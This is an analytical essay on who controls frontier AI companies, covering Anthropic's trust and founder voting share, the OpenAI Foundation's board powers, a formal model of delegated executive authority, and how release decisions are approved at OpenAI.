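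How likely the trust is to act depends on who the trustees are. The design calls for five. Under the 2023 arrangements, they serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the directors and the CEO, so the CEO has some say in who might one day remove him. The original five, listed in Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. By January 2026 only Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, remained. He now chairs the trust, and his colleagues include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trust looks to thezvi like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That may not matter much when the trustees are judging a CEO's honesty, but it would matter in a technical dispute about a model.

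The trust has been slow to use its power. Under the earlier charter it could elect a majority of directors from May 2027 or once the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone. But according to a forum comment by Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, trust-appointed directors became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. Fried and Reiter counted Daniela Amodei as one of the four trust-appointed directors that month. The trust's majority therefore depended on a founder who was also the company's president and the CEO's sister. The listing plan improved on this by moving her to a seat that shareholders elect.

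Trustees can also move into management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the global affairs chief who reports to Daniela Amodei, was a trustee in January 2026, months before his appointment. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid a fight with its president, though there is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with the company.

The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, the CEO of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report on KSL. Neither is a founder or an AI researcher. Only independent directors sit on the audit and compensation committees, but Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill that committee but exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors.

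Once the founders' share expires, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms. An investor who bought most of the ordinary shares would then need more than one annual election to replace all the directors those shares elect. The trust would still choose a majority of the directors, and without the founders' votes to oppose it, it would be the most powerful body in the company.

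### Who can remove the trust

A supermajority of shareholders can abolish or amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's advisers described this as a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". The required supermajority rises over time. Anthropic did not publish the figure when it set up the trust, but later reports put it at 85% of the voting power.

If that rule still applies and the founders' share counts towards its 85% threshold, outside shareholders cannot meet it, because all the Class A shares together cast only 49.9% of the votes. The founders start with 50.1% and could meet it with other shareholders' support. They need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they hold themselves.

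Leaving the founders' special share out of the count would barely help outsiders. With 2% of the Class A shares each, the seven founders would hold 14% of the votes. Other shareholders, with the remaining 86%, could reach the threshold only if they voted almost 99% of their shares for removal, and large public companies do not get turnout that high. If each founder held just over 2.1%, the seven would have more than 15% of the votes and could block removal on their own.

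The rule in the prospectus may be different. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests that the employees' Class E shares count here. Under either version, the kill switch now mainly protects the founders. Fried and Reiter, who wrote before the founders' share became public, described it as protection for investors against the trustees. Trustees who planned to dismiss Dario Amodei would have to consider whether his co-founders and staff would abolish the trust in response. The trustees could probably act first, since directors can dismiss a CEO faster than shareholders can arrange a vote, but a new board might reappoint him.

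### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that originally ran the whole organisation, holds the control rights at OpenAI in order to protect the company's stated purpose. It appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so no shareholder elects them.

A special class of shares gives the Foundation most of the votes for directors, although it owned only 26% of the company after the reorganisation in October 2025. Microsoft owned 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47%. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, or two on a board of seven, if the holders of two-thirds of their votes agree.

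If votes followed ownership, a two-thirds majority of the 74% held outside the Foundation required 49.3% of all shares. The investors and employees could not reach that without Microsoft, which needed the votes of just under half of their shares. Fried and Reiter think the power to remove directors has "little bite", since the Foundation could immediately fill the empty seats with people of its own choosing.

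In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its non-profit, the Foundation, into a large shareholder that no longer controlled the company. The Japanese investment company SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the old structure, which capped investors' profits. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it does much of its business, had authority over the non-profit. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

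The attorneys general set their final conditions that October. They required the Foundation to keep its power over the company's directors and expected it to use that power to further the mission. Most of the company's directors had to be independent of management, and on safety and security matters directors had to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation also had to keep its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can delay a release, under a chair who does not sit on the company's board. If OpenAI breaks these conditions, the attorneys general can intervene.

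The two boards are almost identical. After the reorganisation, Altman and seven independent directors sat on the Foundation's board, and the company's board consisted of all of them except Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the SSC. Kolter can attend every company board meeting as an observer but has no vote, according to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

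Four of the seven company directors could therefore dismiss Altman as CEO, and largely the same people, acting for the Foundation, could then remove him from the company's board. The overlap gives the Foundation's directors the same information as the company's directors, an advantage over Anthropic's trustees, who depend on what Anthropic tells them. But it also removes a second opinion, because if the company's board were too lenient with Altman, the Foundation's directors would have to correct a mistake that nearly all of them had just made.

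Altman may also have helped choose the current directors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that Altman selected the current board himself. This overstates his role, since Adam D'Angelo, who is still a director, was among those who dismissed him in 2023. But the other independent directors all joined after the dismissal, knowing that it had failed.

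| Company | Founder-leader | Who elects the directors | Who could dismiss the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg casting most of the votes | The directors, whom he could then replace |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Shareholders, with power concentrated in Musk | The directors, but Musk has the most power over who they are |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The trust elects four; the founders can choose the other three | The trust's four directors, if they agree |
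| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation elects all of them | Any four of the seven company directors |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Alphabet controls the subsidiary | Alphabet's management |

### The argument for founder control

Anthropic told investors that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That claim justifies giving them a majority of the shareholder vote only if investors in control would erode the mission, the founders will protect it, and the founders' judgement will stay sound for as long as they hold the votes.

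There is good evidence that investors push against a mission when it costs them money. SoftBank, for example, attached its condition to funding that OpenAI wanted. Investors can also make a company safer. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. For years before that, shareholder activists had tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings, and the company had resisted them. Zuckerberg's votes as founder meant that he never had to give in to their requests for more care.

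Whether founders protect a mission is harder to judge. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which reduces their personal gain from a risky launch but doesn't remove the incentive. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected before the listing, one-fifth of even a 1% stake would be worth $3 billion. The company also told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. That choice may have been a sacrifice or an ordinary decision to concentrate on what sells best.

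The founders have also relaxed their own rules. Anthropic used to pause work on models it might classify as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter quote. Supporters can reply that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. Still, the pressure to change the rule came from competitors, and voting arrangements do not protect a company from that pressure.

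The premise about sound judgement is the weakest, because the founders' votes have no time limit. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued against permanent control in general, because a founder's special insight tends to fade as the business changes, while the harm from poor leadership grows. Anthropic is partly protected, since four of its seven founders can outvote one whose judgement has failed. But all seven left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since, so they may well make the same mistakes at the same time.

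In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), the management scholar Noam Wasserman studied founder control at 6,130 American start-ups. He counted one degree of control if a founder was still CEO and another if founders controlled the board. Each degree was associated with a 17.1% to 22.0% lower pre-money valuation, which is what investors judge a company to be worth before they put in new money. If the two reductions compound, a start-up worth $100 million without founder control would be worth between $61 million and $69 million with both degrees.

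Wasserman's explanation is that a growing company needs money and experienced people, and that investors and experienced hires tend to ask for some control in return. A founder who refuses keeps control but leaves the company short of money and experience. A rival explanation is that investors demand less control of companies they think less of, or never invest in them at all, so founders stay in charge of the weaker ones. The result is only a correlation, so it does not show that removing a founder would raise a company's value by a fifth.

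His earlier article *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) helps explain why the leaders of large AI companies are a poor match for his sample. Among 212 start-ups, half the founders were no longer CEO after three years, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. Zuckerberg and Amodei both did, so they are exceptions. Anthropic also avoided the trade-off Wasserman describes, because its founders still held 50.1% of the vote after it had raised $141 billion by mid-2026.

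Wasserman's finding that founder-controlled companies have lower valuations is evidence against the belief that founders generally know best. If they did, investors should pay more for the companies they control. The finding is weaker evidence against a founder who wants to give up profit for safety. That founder could accept all of Wasserman's numbers without changing course, since the mission might require a lower valuation.

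### Fried's argument against mission guardians

Giving control to a mission guardian avoids relying on the founders' judgement. The usual objection is that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and his co-author Idan Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians can also do too much. A company can reward directors for raising profits, but nobody can write a similar incentive for benefiting humanity. If investors also cannot dismiss the guardians, the guardians answer only to themselves. They may then harm both investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

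Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever took control of finances and operations but agreed to a board on which independent directors, who chose their own successors, would protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement held for two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Several US states sold Unilever securities, lawsuits followed and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, though some of that loss probably had other causes, including its failed bid for a large consumer health business. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli partner what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

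Whoever can amend a company's rules may be able to remove an independent director whom nobody can formally dismiss. In late 2025 Unilever moved Ben & Jerry's into a separate ice cream company, which rewrote the bylaws and imposed a nine-year term limit. That made the board's chair and two other directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned when the new owner required them to sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

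Fried and Reiter's other example is Altman's dismissal, which put the investors' entire stake at risk and ended with Altman back in charge. Researchers with a reputation for caution later started rival companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis. They prefer Anthropic's design because they expect trustees who know that shareholders can remove them to avoid extreme decisions. Fried told Gioino that even this arrangement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, since managers need one more body to agree. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who had first-hand experience of a guardian board, did not set one up at their own companies.

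Two failures are a small sample, and OpenAI is an awkward example of guardians who pursued safety too hard, since WilmerHale's review did not put the dismissal down to product safety. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may simply have disliked Altman, but reply that the damage was the same. Ordinary directors also fall out with chief executives, however, and some of them handle it badly. The later departures don't prove much either. Sutskever's doubts about Altman were older than the dismissal, so he might have left even if the board had done nothing. (Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

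Successful guardians are also harder to find than failed ones. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI became case studies because their disputes became public, but a CEO who drops a risky plan because he expects the board to object leaves no public record of it. Kolter, citing confidentiality, declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

The best reply to Fried and Reiter is that most of the people a dangerous model could hurt own no shares, so they have no vote on whether to keep the guardians. Fried and Reiter recognise that guardians could benefit society, and they don't claim to know whether OpenAI would be better without them. They also expect that investors would leave the guardians in place if humanity were really at risk. But the guardians and the investors would most likely disagree about whether it was, with test results that were hard to interpret and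 a great deal of money depending on the answer. A kill switch would let the investors settle that disagreement.

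## Delegated authority: what presidents, finance chiefs and operating chiefs decide

Most of a company's decisions never reach a shareholder vote or a board meeting. The CEO makes a few of them and leaves the rest to presidents, finance chiefs and other executives, most of whom he can overrule or dismiss. They can still have a good deal of real authority, depending largely on how well informed the CEO is and how much he trusts them.

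### A model of formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss who has the formal right to decide and a subordinate who may know more. Suppose the boss is a founder and the subordinate is one of his executives. They can carry out one project or none, and at first they cannot tell the projects apart. Each can try to find out what the projects are worth. The founder succeeds with probability E and the executive with probability e. Each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last.

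If the founder learns what the projects are worth, he picks the one he likes best, which is worth B to him. If only the executive learns this, she proposes the one she likes best, which is worth b to her. He accepts because her favourite is worth α·B to him on average, which is better than doing nothing. Here α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests agree. If neither learns what the projects are worth, they do nothing, because some projects are so bad that choosing without knowing would be a mistake.

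The founder's expected payoff is therefore:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of his effort

The first term covers cases where he knows enough to choose for himself, and the second covers cases where he follows the executive. She receives b when her proposal goes through and β·b on average when he chooses, where β plays the same role for her as α does for him.

The paper leaves the numbers open. Suppose that B and b are both 1, that α is 0.5, and that effort costs the founder E² and the executive e². The founder keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains him. More effort makes him likelier to get his favourite project, worth 1, but he gives up the 0.5e he could have expected from following the executive. The marginal cost of E² is 2E, so he stops where

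1 − 0.5e = 2E

The executive's effort pays off only when the founder is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E. Her marginal cost is 2e, so she stops where

1 − E = 2e

The second equation gives e = (1 − E)/2. Putting that into the first gives 0.75 = 1.75E, so E is 3/7, or about 0.43, and e is 2/7, or about 0.29. Her proposal decides the matter when she is informed and he is not, which has a probability of 4/7 × 2/7 = 8/49, or about 16%.

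Suppose the founder is busier, so that the same effort costs him 4E². His marginal cost becomes 8E, and the executive's equation does not change. Substituting as before gives 0.75 = 7.75E, so E falls to 3/31, about 0.10, and e rises to 14/31, about 0.45. The executive's proposal determines the outcome with probability 28/31 × 14/31 = 392/961, or 41%.

| What happens | Founder's cost is E² | Founder's cost is 4E² |
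|---|---|---|
| The founder chooses for himself | 42.9% | 9.7% |
| The executive's proposal decides | 16.3% | 40.8% |
| Neither is informed and nothing happens | 40.8% | 49.5% |

The founder has the same formal right in both columns, but the executive's share of the decisions is two and a half times as large in the second. The increase comes partly from the founder checking less and partly from the executive working harder because he is less likely to overrule her. The founder would still rather be less busy, because his expected payoff drops from 0.33 to 0.26.

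He could also give her the decision and give up his right to overrule her. If β is 0.5, that would lower his payoff from 0.33 to 0.30 when checking takes little of his time, and by less than 0.01 when it takes a lot. The right to overrule her is therefore worth almost nothing to a very busy founder.

Trust also affects how often an executive decides. With the original costs, an executive whose interests are close to the founder's (α of 0.9) decides 21% of the time. This falls to 13% when their interests are far apart (α of 0.1), because the founder puts more effort into checking for himself.

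The founder may also depend on the executive to make checking easier, for instance by telling him which projects are worth examining. Suppose she can cut his cost of checking from 4E² to E². If β is 0.5, doing so raises her own payoff from 0.25 to 0.30, so she helps him. If β is 0.2, it lowers her payoff from 0.22 to 0.17, so she doesn't. The executives who expect to lose most from a founder's choices therefore have the most reason to withhold this help.

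Aghion and Tirole also argued that urgency gives subordinates more real authority. A boss who has to launch a product before it goes out of date investigates briefly, or not at all, and approves what the subordinate proposes. AI companies replace their models every few months, so their executives may have more real authority than people with the same titles in slower industries.

### When founders do not behave like the model

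In the model, the founder knows when he is uninformed and never acts alone when he is. A real founder may be confident about a subject he has not studied, especially if past successes have taught his followers to trust his instincts. He then acts as though E were 1, and the executive's proposals don't affect the decision, however much she knows. Her equation implies that she should stop preparing them.

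In the model, he also has no reason to keep her out of a meeting, because her advice is free and following it never leaves him worse off on average. If her favourite project might lose him money, however, he would approve a proposal only after seeing evidence that ruled out the loss-making project. An executive known for disagreeing with the founder therefore needs figures that the founder can check, while one he trusts needs only a recommendation.

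Finance chiefs don't fit the model well. In the model, the executive looks for something worth doing, but a finance chief spends much of her time arguing against things the founder already wants to do. The finding that close checking discourages effort also doesn't apply to every kind of work. Aghion and Tirole expect closer checking to improve behaviour where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement.

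A founder who works with the same people for years may also defer to them on small matters to keep them motivated, and overrule them only on large ones. In that case, a long record of approvals is weak evidence of who would win an important dispute. The number of times a founder overrules people is not much better evidence, since it leaves out every proposal they dropped because they expected a refusal.

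### The jobs a second-in-command can have

The model treats all subordinates alike, but companies appoint a second-in-command for different reasons. Bennett and Miles (2006), in *Second in Command*, compared asking what makes a great COO to asking what makes a great candidate for US vice president, because the answer depends on the CEO or the presidential candidate. They had talked at length with dozens of COOs and with CEOs who had worked with one, according to Capacity Building Solutions' *Second in Command* (2024). They concluded that people describe the job differently because companies' reasons for creating it differ. Bennett said there was no agreed description of the work or even of its title, according to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Demystify Role of COO in New Book* (2006).

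Their article describes seven versions of the job. An executor carries out the CEO's strategy day to day. A change agent comes in to lead a particular overhaul, and a mentor steadies a young or inexperienced CEO. The "other half" supplies skills the CEO lacks, while a partner shares leadership with a CEO who prefers to work in a pair. The heir apparent is learning to take over. The MVP has the title mainly so that a rival cannot hire her away.

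These jobs carry very different amounts of authority. An executor can manage thousands of employees and still have little say over the plan they are carrying out. A mentor may have almost nobody reporting to her but regularly change the CEO's mind. An MVP may receive the title without gaining authority over any new decisions.

A founder who prefers to represent an organisation publicly can leave nearly all of its internal management to someone else. At the housing charity Habitat for Humanity, for example, the COO, David Williams, ran the organisation internally from 2000 to 2004 and managed all the other senior managers, while the founder, Millard Fuller, represented it to the world (Bridgespan, 2016). Such an arrangement lasts only as long as the founder wants it to. Bennett and Miles open their article with Ray Lane, the COO of the software company Oracle, who parted ways with its founder,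 Larry Ellison, in 2000. A later guide in *Ivey Business Journal*, *capturing the value that a chief operating officer can bring*, places much of the responsibility for making the role work on the CEO, who needs a great deal of discipline to do so.

### OpenAI's second-in-command, from Lightcap to Brockman

Brad Lightcap came closest to the executor. He had worked with Sam Altman at the start-up investor Y Combinator, joined OpenAI as its finance chief in 2018 and became COO in 2022. Business Today's *OpenAI longtime executive Brad Lightcap announces exit, teases next move* quotes his farewell note, in which he recalled building OpenAI's first finance, legal, people, security and sales teams.

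In May 2025, Altman announced that Fidji Simo would join above Lightcap as CEO of Applications, in charge of business operations and products. She had run the Facebook app at Meta and then led the grocery delivery company Instacart through its stock market listing, experience that OpenAI's founders lacked. Сизов (2026), in *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI*, reports that Lightcap, finance chief Sarah Friar and Kevin Weil, a senior product executive, began reporting to her while Altman concentrated on research, computing power and safety.

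That split resembles what Aghion and Tirole would predict. In their model, a boss keeps the decisions that matter most to him and delegates those that matter more to his subordinate or that he can trust her to make. Altman kept the decisions about which models to build and how much computing capacity to buy. Simo received a large organisation, but its budget and products depended heavily on the decisions he had kept.

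Simo went on medical leave in April 2026 because of a chronic illness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back*, Greg Brockman took over products in her absence, while Friar, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and revenue chief Denise Dresser covered the business side. Lightcap moved to "special projects" at the same time. He reported directly to Altman again but lost most of the work he had supervised.

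In July, Simo gave up her full-time job because of illness and became a part-time adviser. Since she did not leave over a quarrel with Altman, her departure shows fairly clearly what happened to her authority. Brockman, Friar and Kwon divided her duties, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's CEO Of Applications Fidji Simo To Step Down Amid Health Struggles*, and OpenAI did not fill her post with another outsider. Weber would have said that OpenAI had not fully routinised the position, since it did not outlast the person Altman had created it for.

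Most of that authority ended up with Brockman, a founder. In May, his temporary responsibility for products became permanent, on top of his infrastructure work, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team*. In August, he removed Dresser as revenue chief after eight months. In October, Uday Ruddarraju became head of the computing organisation, reporting directly to Brockman, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15*. When OpenAI broke up its robotics team in November, Brockman took over the applied work and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over the research, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*.

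By December, Brockman was setting goals for the whole company, in a memo that at many companies would come from the CEO. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that he told staff revenue would replace weekly users as the main measure of success, and that paying customers would sometimes get new capabilities before everyone else. He also told them to resist any business pressure that got in the way of the mission. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) adds that he wanted most projects to show results within about six months.

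Under the model, there are two possible reasons for Brockman's rise. Altman spent part of 2026 on a trial and on raising money, which left him less time to check other people's decisions. He also has reason to trust Brockman, who resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. A simpler explanation is that the other candidates had left. Altman could presumably still move responsibilities away from Brockman, as he did with Lightcap, but Brockman is much harder to replace and would be a stronger opponent in a dispute.

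### Sarah Friar and the limits of a finance chief's advice

Friar's disagreement with Altman is the best-documented test of delegated authority at OpenAI, although most of the evidence comes from one outlet. She joined from Nextdoor in 2024. In April 2026 The Information reported that she doubted OpenAI would be ready to list its shares that year, while Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*, which relays the report, says she also questioned whether slowing revenue growth could support his plan to spend about $600 billion on servers.

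She was also concerned that much of the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised was due to come from Amazon and Nvidia, which supply its cloud computing and chips. A company may find it awkward to buy less from suppliers that are also its shareholders.

According to the same report, Altman responded by leaving Friar out of several discussions about infrastructure and raising capital. Dagens' *Something's off in OpenAI's leadership ranks* adds that people noticed her absence from one important financial meeting because she had attended an earlier discussion of the same subject. Outlook Business and Dagens both rely on The Information's account of these private meetings, so they count as a single source.

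Dagens also notes that Friar had reported to Simo rather than Altman since August 2025, which is unusual for a finance chief, particularly one preparing a company for the stock market. The change was probably part of creating Simo's role rather than a punishment for disagreeing, because it came about eight months before the reports of a dispute and also applied to Lightcap and Weil. It may still have reduced Friar's influence, since an extra manager between a finance chief and the CEO gives the CEO more opportunities to make decisions without hearing from the finance chief.

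If the report is right, Altman did not act as the founder in the model would. Doubting her judgement would have been a reason to study the spending plan more closely himself, but hardly to hear less about it. He may have already known her view and thought that repeating it would slow the talks down. Or they may have agreed on the facts and differed over how much risk to take. In that case, more information would not have settled the disagreement, and he had the formal authority to decide.

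Friar got close to the timing she reportedly wanted for the listing. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but by early July reports had emerged that it would wait until at least the next year. On 19 August she told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). In September Altman said the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026).

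It is hard to say how much of this was her doing. Mint attributes the later date to safety concerns and an uncertain economy. Reports of a delay came months before autumn's disappointing revenue figures, so those figures cannot have been the original reason. She also had some leverage that Altman could not take away by leaving her out of meetings, because US securities law requires a company's chief financial officer to sign the registration statement before it can sell shares to the public. OpenAI could replace a finance chief who refused, but investors would want to know why she had gone.

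She seems to have had less success on spending. In October, OpenAI still aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing capacity by 2030, according to UA.News' *OpenAI infrastructure chief Katti to leave role and become adviser*. Her reported worry looks more reasonable now than it did in April. NTV cites an estimate that OpenAI will use $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it forecast in February, which implies an earlier figure of around $25 billion. Annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to the end of November, roughly 20% below the internal goal.

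Altman's side can argue that OpenAI will need the servers if revenue grows as much as it could, and that it can't order them at the last minute. Third-quarter revenue rose by about half, to $10 billion, and the company has told investors that annual revenue could triple to about $105 billion in 2027. The outcome will not settle who had the better judgement in April, since a risky plan can succeed and a company can lose its market by being prudent.

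Friar was still finance chief in December, after the executive she reported to had left. In San Francisco on 3 December, she said that investors ask her first about trust and then about how OpenAI will make money from its many users, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*. She said the company would hold back a model that was too capable to release safely, and that slowing work on its most advanced models would save little computing cost. She also put annualised advertising revenue at $3 billion, but said that the figure came from a single busy shopping day and that she did not want to oversell it. With Simo gone, Friar's influence over the next spending plan will depend a good deal on whether she joins the discussions where Altman and Brockman settle it.

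### Daniela Amodei and the executives at xAI

Daniela Amodei's operating job at Anthropic resembles Simo's, but her authority does not come only from her brother. She chairs the board and has her own vote as a founder, so he could not bring in a new executive above her, as Altman did with Lightcap, without risking a dispute among the founders. The senior executives who report to her also give her much of the information a CEO needs to overrule anyone.

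She is probably both "partner" and "other half" in Bennett and Miles's terms, since her brother is a scientist and her career has been in operations, people and policy. The siblings left OpenAI together to start the company, which suggests a high α. The model predicts he will rarely check her work and she will decide a great deal.

The drawback of a high α is that an executive who wants the same things as the founder may also share his blind spots. Friar came from outside and had reason to ask whether OpenAI could afford its plans. Amodei is far better protected if she asks her brother an awkward question, but she may be less likely to think of one. If the two have seriously disagreed over a budget or a release, they have kept it private. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, has neither a founder's vote nor a family tie, so his experience would be better evidence of how the company treats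 an executive who objects.

At Elon Musk's xAI, some senior executives left before they could build much trust. Mike Liberatore left as finance chief in July 2025 after about three months, and Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker, took over that October. Ruddarraju led infrastructure engineering at xAI until he moved in July 2025 to OpenAI, where he now runs computing, according to UA.News. A finance chief with three months in the job has barely had time to learn how the company spends its money. In the model's terms, e is low, so even a founder willing to listen would get little useful advice.

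Musk's temperament can't be the whole explanation, because Gwynne Shotwell has worked for him at SpaceX since 2002 and has been its president since 2008. Rockets take years to develop, so she had time to show that she could sell launches and run the company while he concentrated on engineering. xAI was a new company trying to catch up with larger rivals. Its staff worked long hours, and many competitors were ready to hire them. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, but the acquisition does not by itself give Shotwell a say over xAI's models.

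### What heads of people control

The head of people rarely decides whether to release a model, but influences who takes part in the decision. The people department decides which jobs to create within a budget, writes the job descriptions and sets the pay ranges. If safety evaluators are paid well below engineers who train models, the best candidates will tend to choose training, which weakens the evaluation team even if nobody decided to weaken it. Similarly, promoting people for launching products gives staff a reason to avoid work that might delay a launch.

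Her formal authority is usually narrow. Managers choose whom they hire and dismiss, the CEO approves senior appointments, and the directors set the CEO's pay. She gains real authority because managers seldom know employment law or what other people earn, so they tend to accept her proposals. Aghion and Tirole describe this situation, and her real authority is strongest in routine cases that the founder has no time to study.

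Discipline is harder because the people department investigates complaints and advises on dismissals, but its head works for the executives whom some of those complaints concern. If an employee accuses the founder of misleading colleagues, she has to investigate someone who can fire her. She can be much more independent if she can take such a complaint straight to the directors.

Outsiders know little about how AI companies make personnel decisions. The companies publish long reports on how their models behave in tests, but no comparable record of who was promoted or warned. A rare example became public in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they did not sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The people department handled the paperwork. Altman said he had not known about the threat and should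 have, although Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed it. If his account is accurate, the staff who drafted those terms had the real authority over them, even though he had the formal authority.

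## Authority over releases: advice, joint approval and veto

Companies keep most personnel decisions private, but all five developers have published safety frameworks. Some frameworks identify who makes the decisions, while others give little detail about this. The rules matter most when a founder-leader wants to release a model and someone responsible for safety does not.

### Four powers over a release

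An adviser reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but the person who decides can ignore the recommendation. A joint approver has to agree before the release can go ahead. Someone with a veto can stop a release that others have approved. Someone with a power of reversal can overturn the decision later, perhaps after customers have begun to use the model.

Joint approval and a veto can each stop a release, but they have different effects when the holder can't decide. The release waits under joint approval and goes ahead under a veto. Directors who meet every few weeks and hear about a launch late are therefore much better off with joint approval. Deadlock among advisers hardly matters, because the decision-maker can act without them. If a board can't agree on whether to reverse a decision, the original decision stands.

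All four powers also depend on who appoints the holder. A CEO who can replace a joint approver can respond to a refusal by appointing someone who will agree. The refusal would still constrain the CEO somewhat, because replacing the approver takes time and colleagues would ask why she had gone.

Whether a company can reverse a release also depends on how it distributes the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. But Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone could keep a copy, and neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Meta's board can recall those copies.

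### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to review reports from the team that tests models for severe risks. The second version (2025), which sets out the current procedure, counts a harm as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each.

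Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report. The SAG uses the report to judge whether the model has reached a threshold, or asks for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts. If the model has reached a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protections or a more limited release.

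The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or a person he designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. It also appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. The SAG's role is advisory. Leadership can decide without it, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

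OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a few decisions itself. It approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, and it decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a particular model. Its recommendations may also be harder to ignore than the formal rules suggest, because a CEO who overruled a clear warning would have to expect employees to find out. OpenAI records the SAG's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material.

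The power to name a delegate could matter as much as the power to appoint the SAG. OpenAI doesn't require the delegate to be independent of the business, so Sam Altman could hand the decision to Greg Brockman, who runs product and has revenue goals to meet. He could also hand it to a safety executive, who would then have more authority over releases than the SAG. OpenAI doesn't routinely publish who made the decision on each model.

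In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* allows a model to go ahead if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't identify who approves this and refers readers back to the 2025 procedure. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee severe risks for EU purposes, but it is unclear whether they could stop a release.

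### The board's power to delay or reverse

OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information from management. News reports differed on whether the committee could stop a release by itself. The Decoder reported in September 2024 that the committee shared the power to delay a release with the full board, while UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that the committee could halt one on its own. The October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general supports UNB's account, because it let the committee halt a release even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release.

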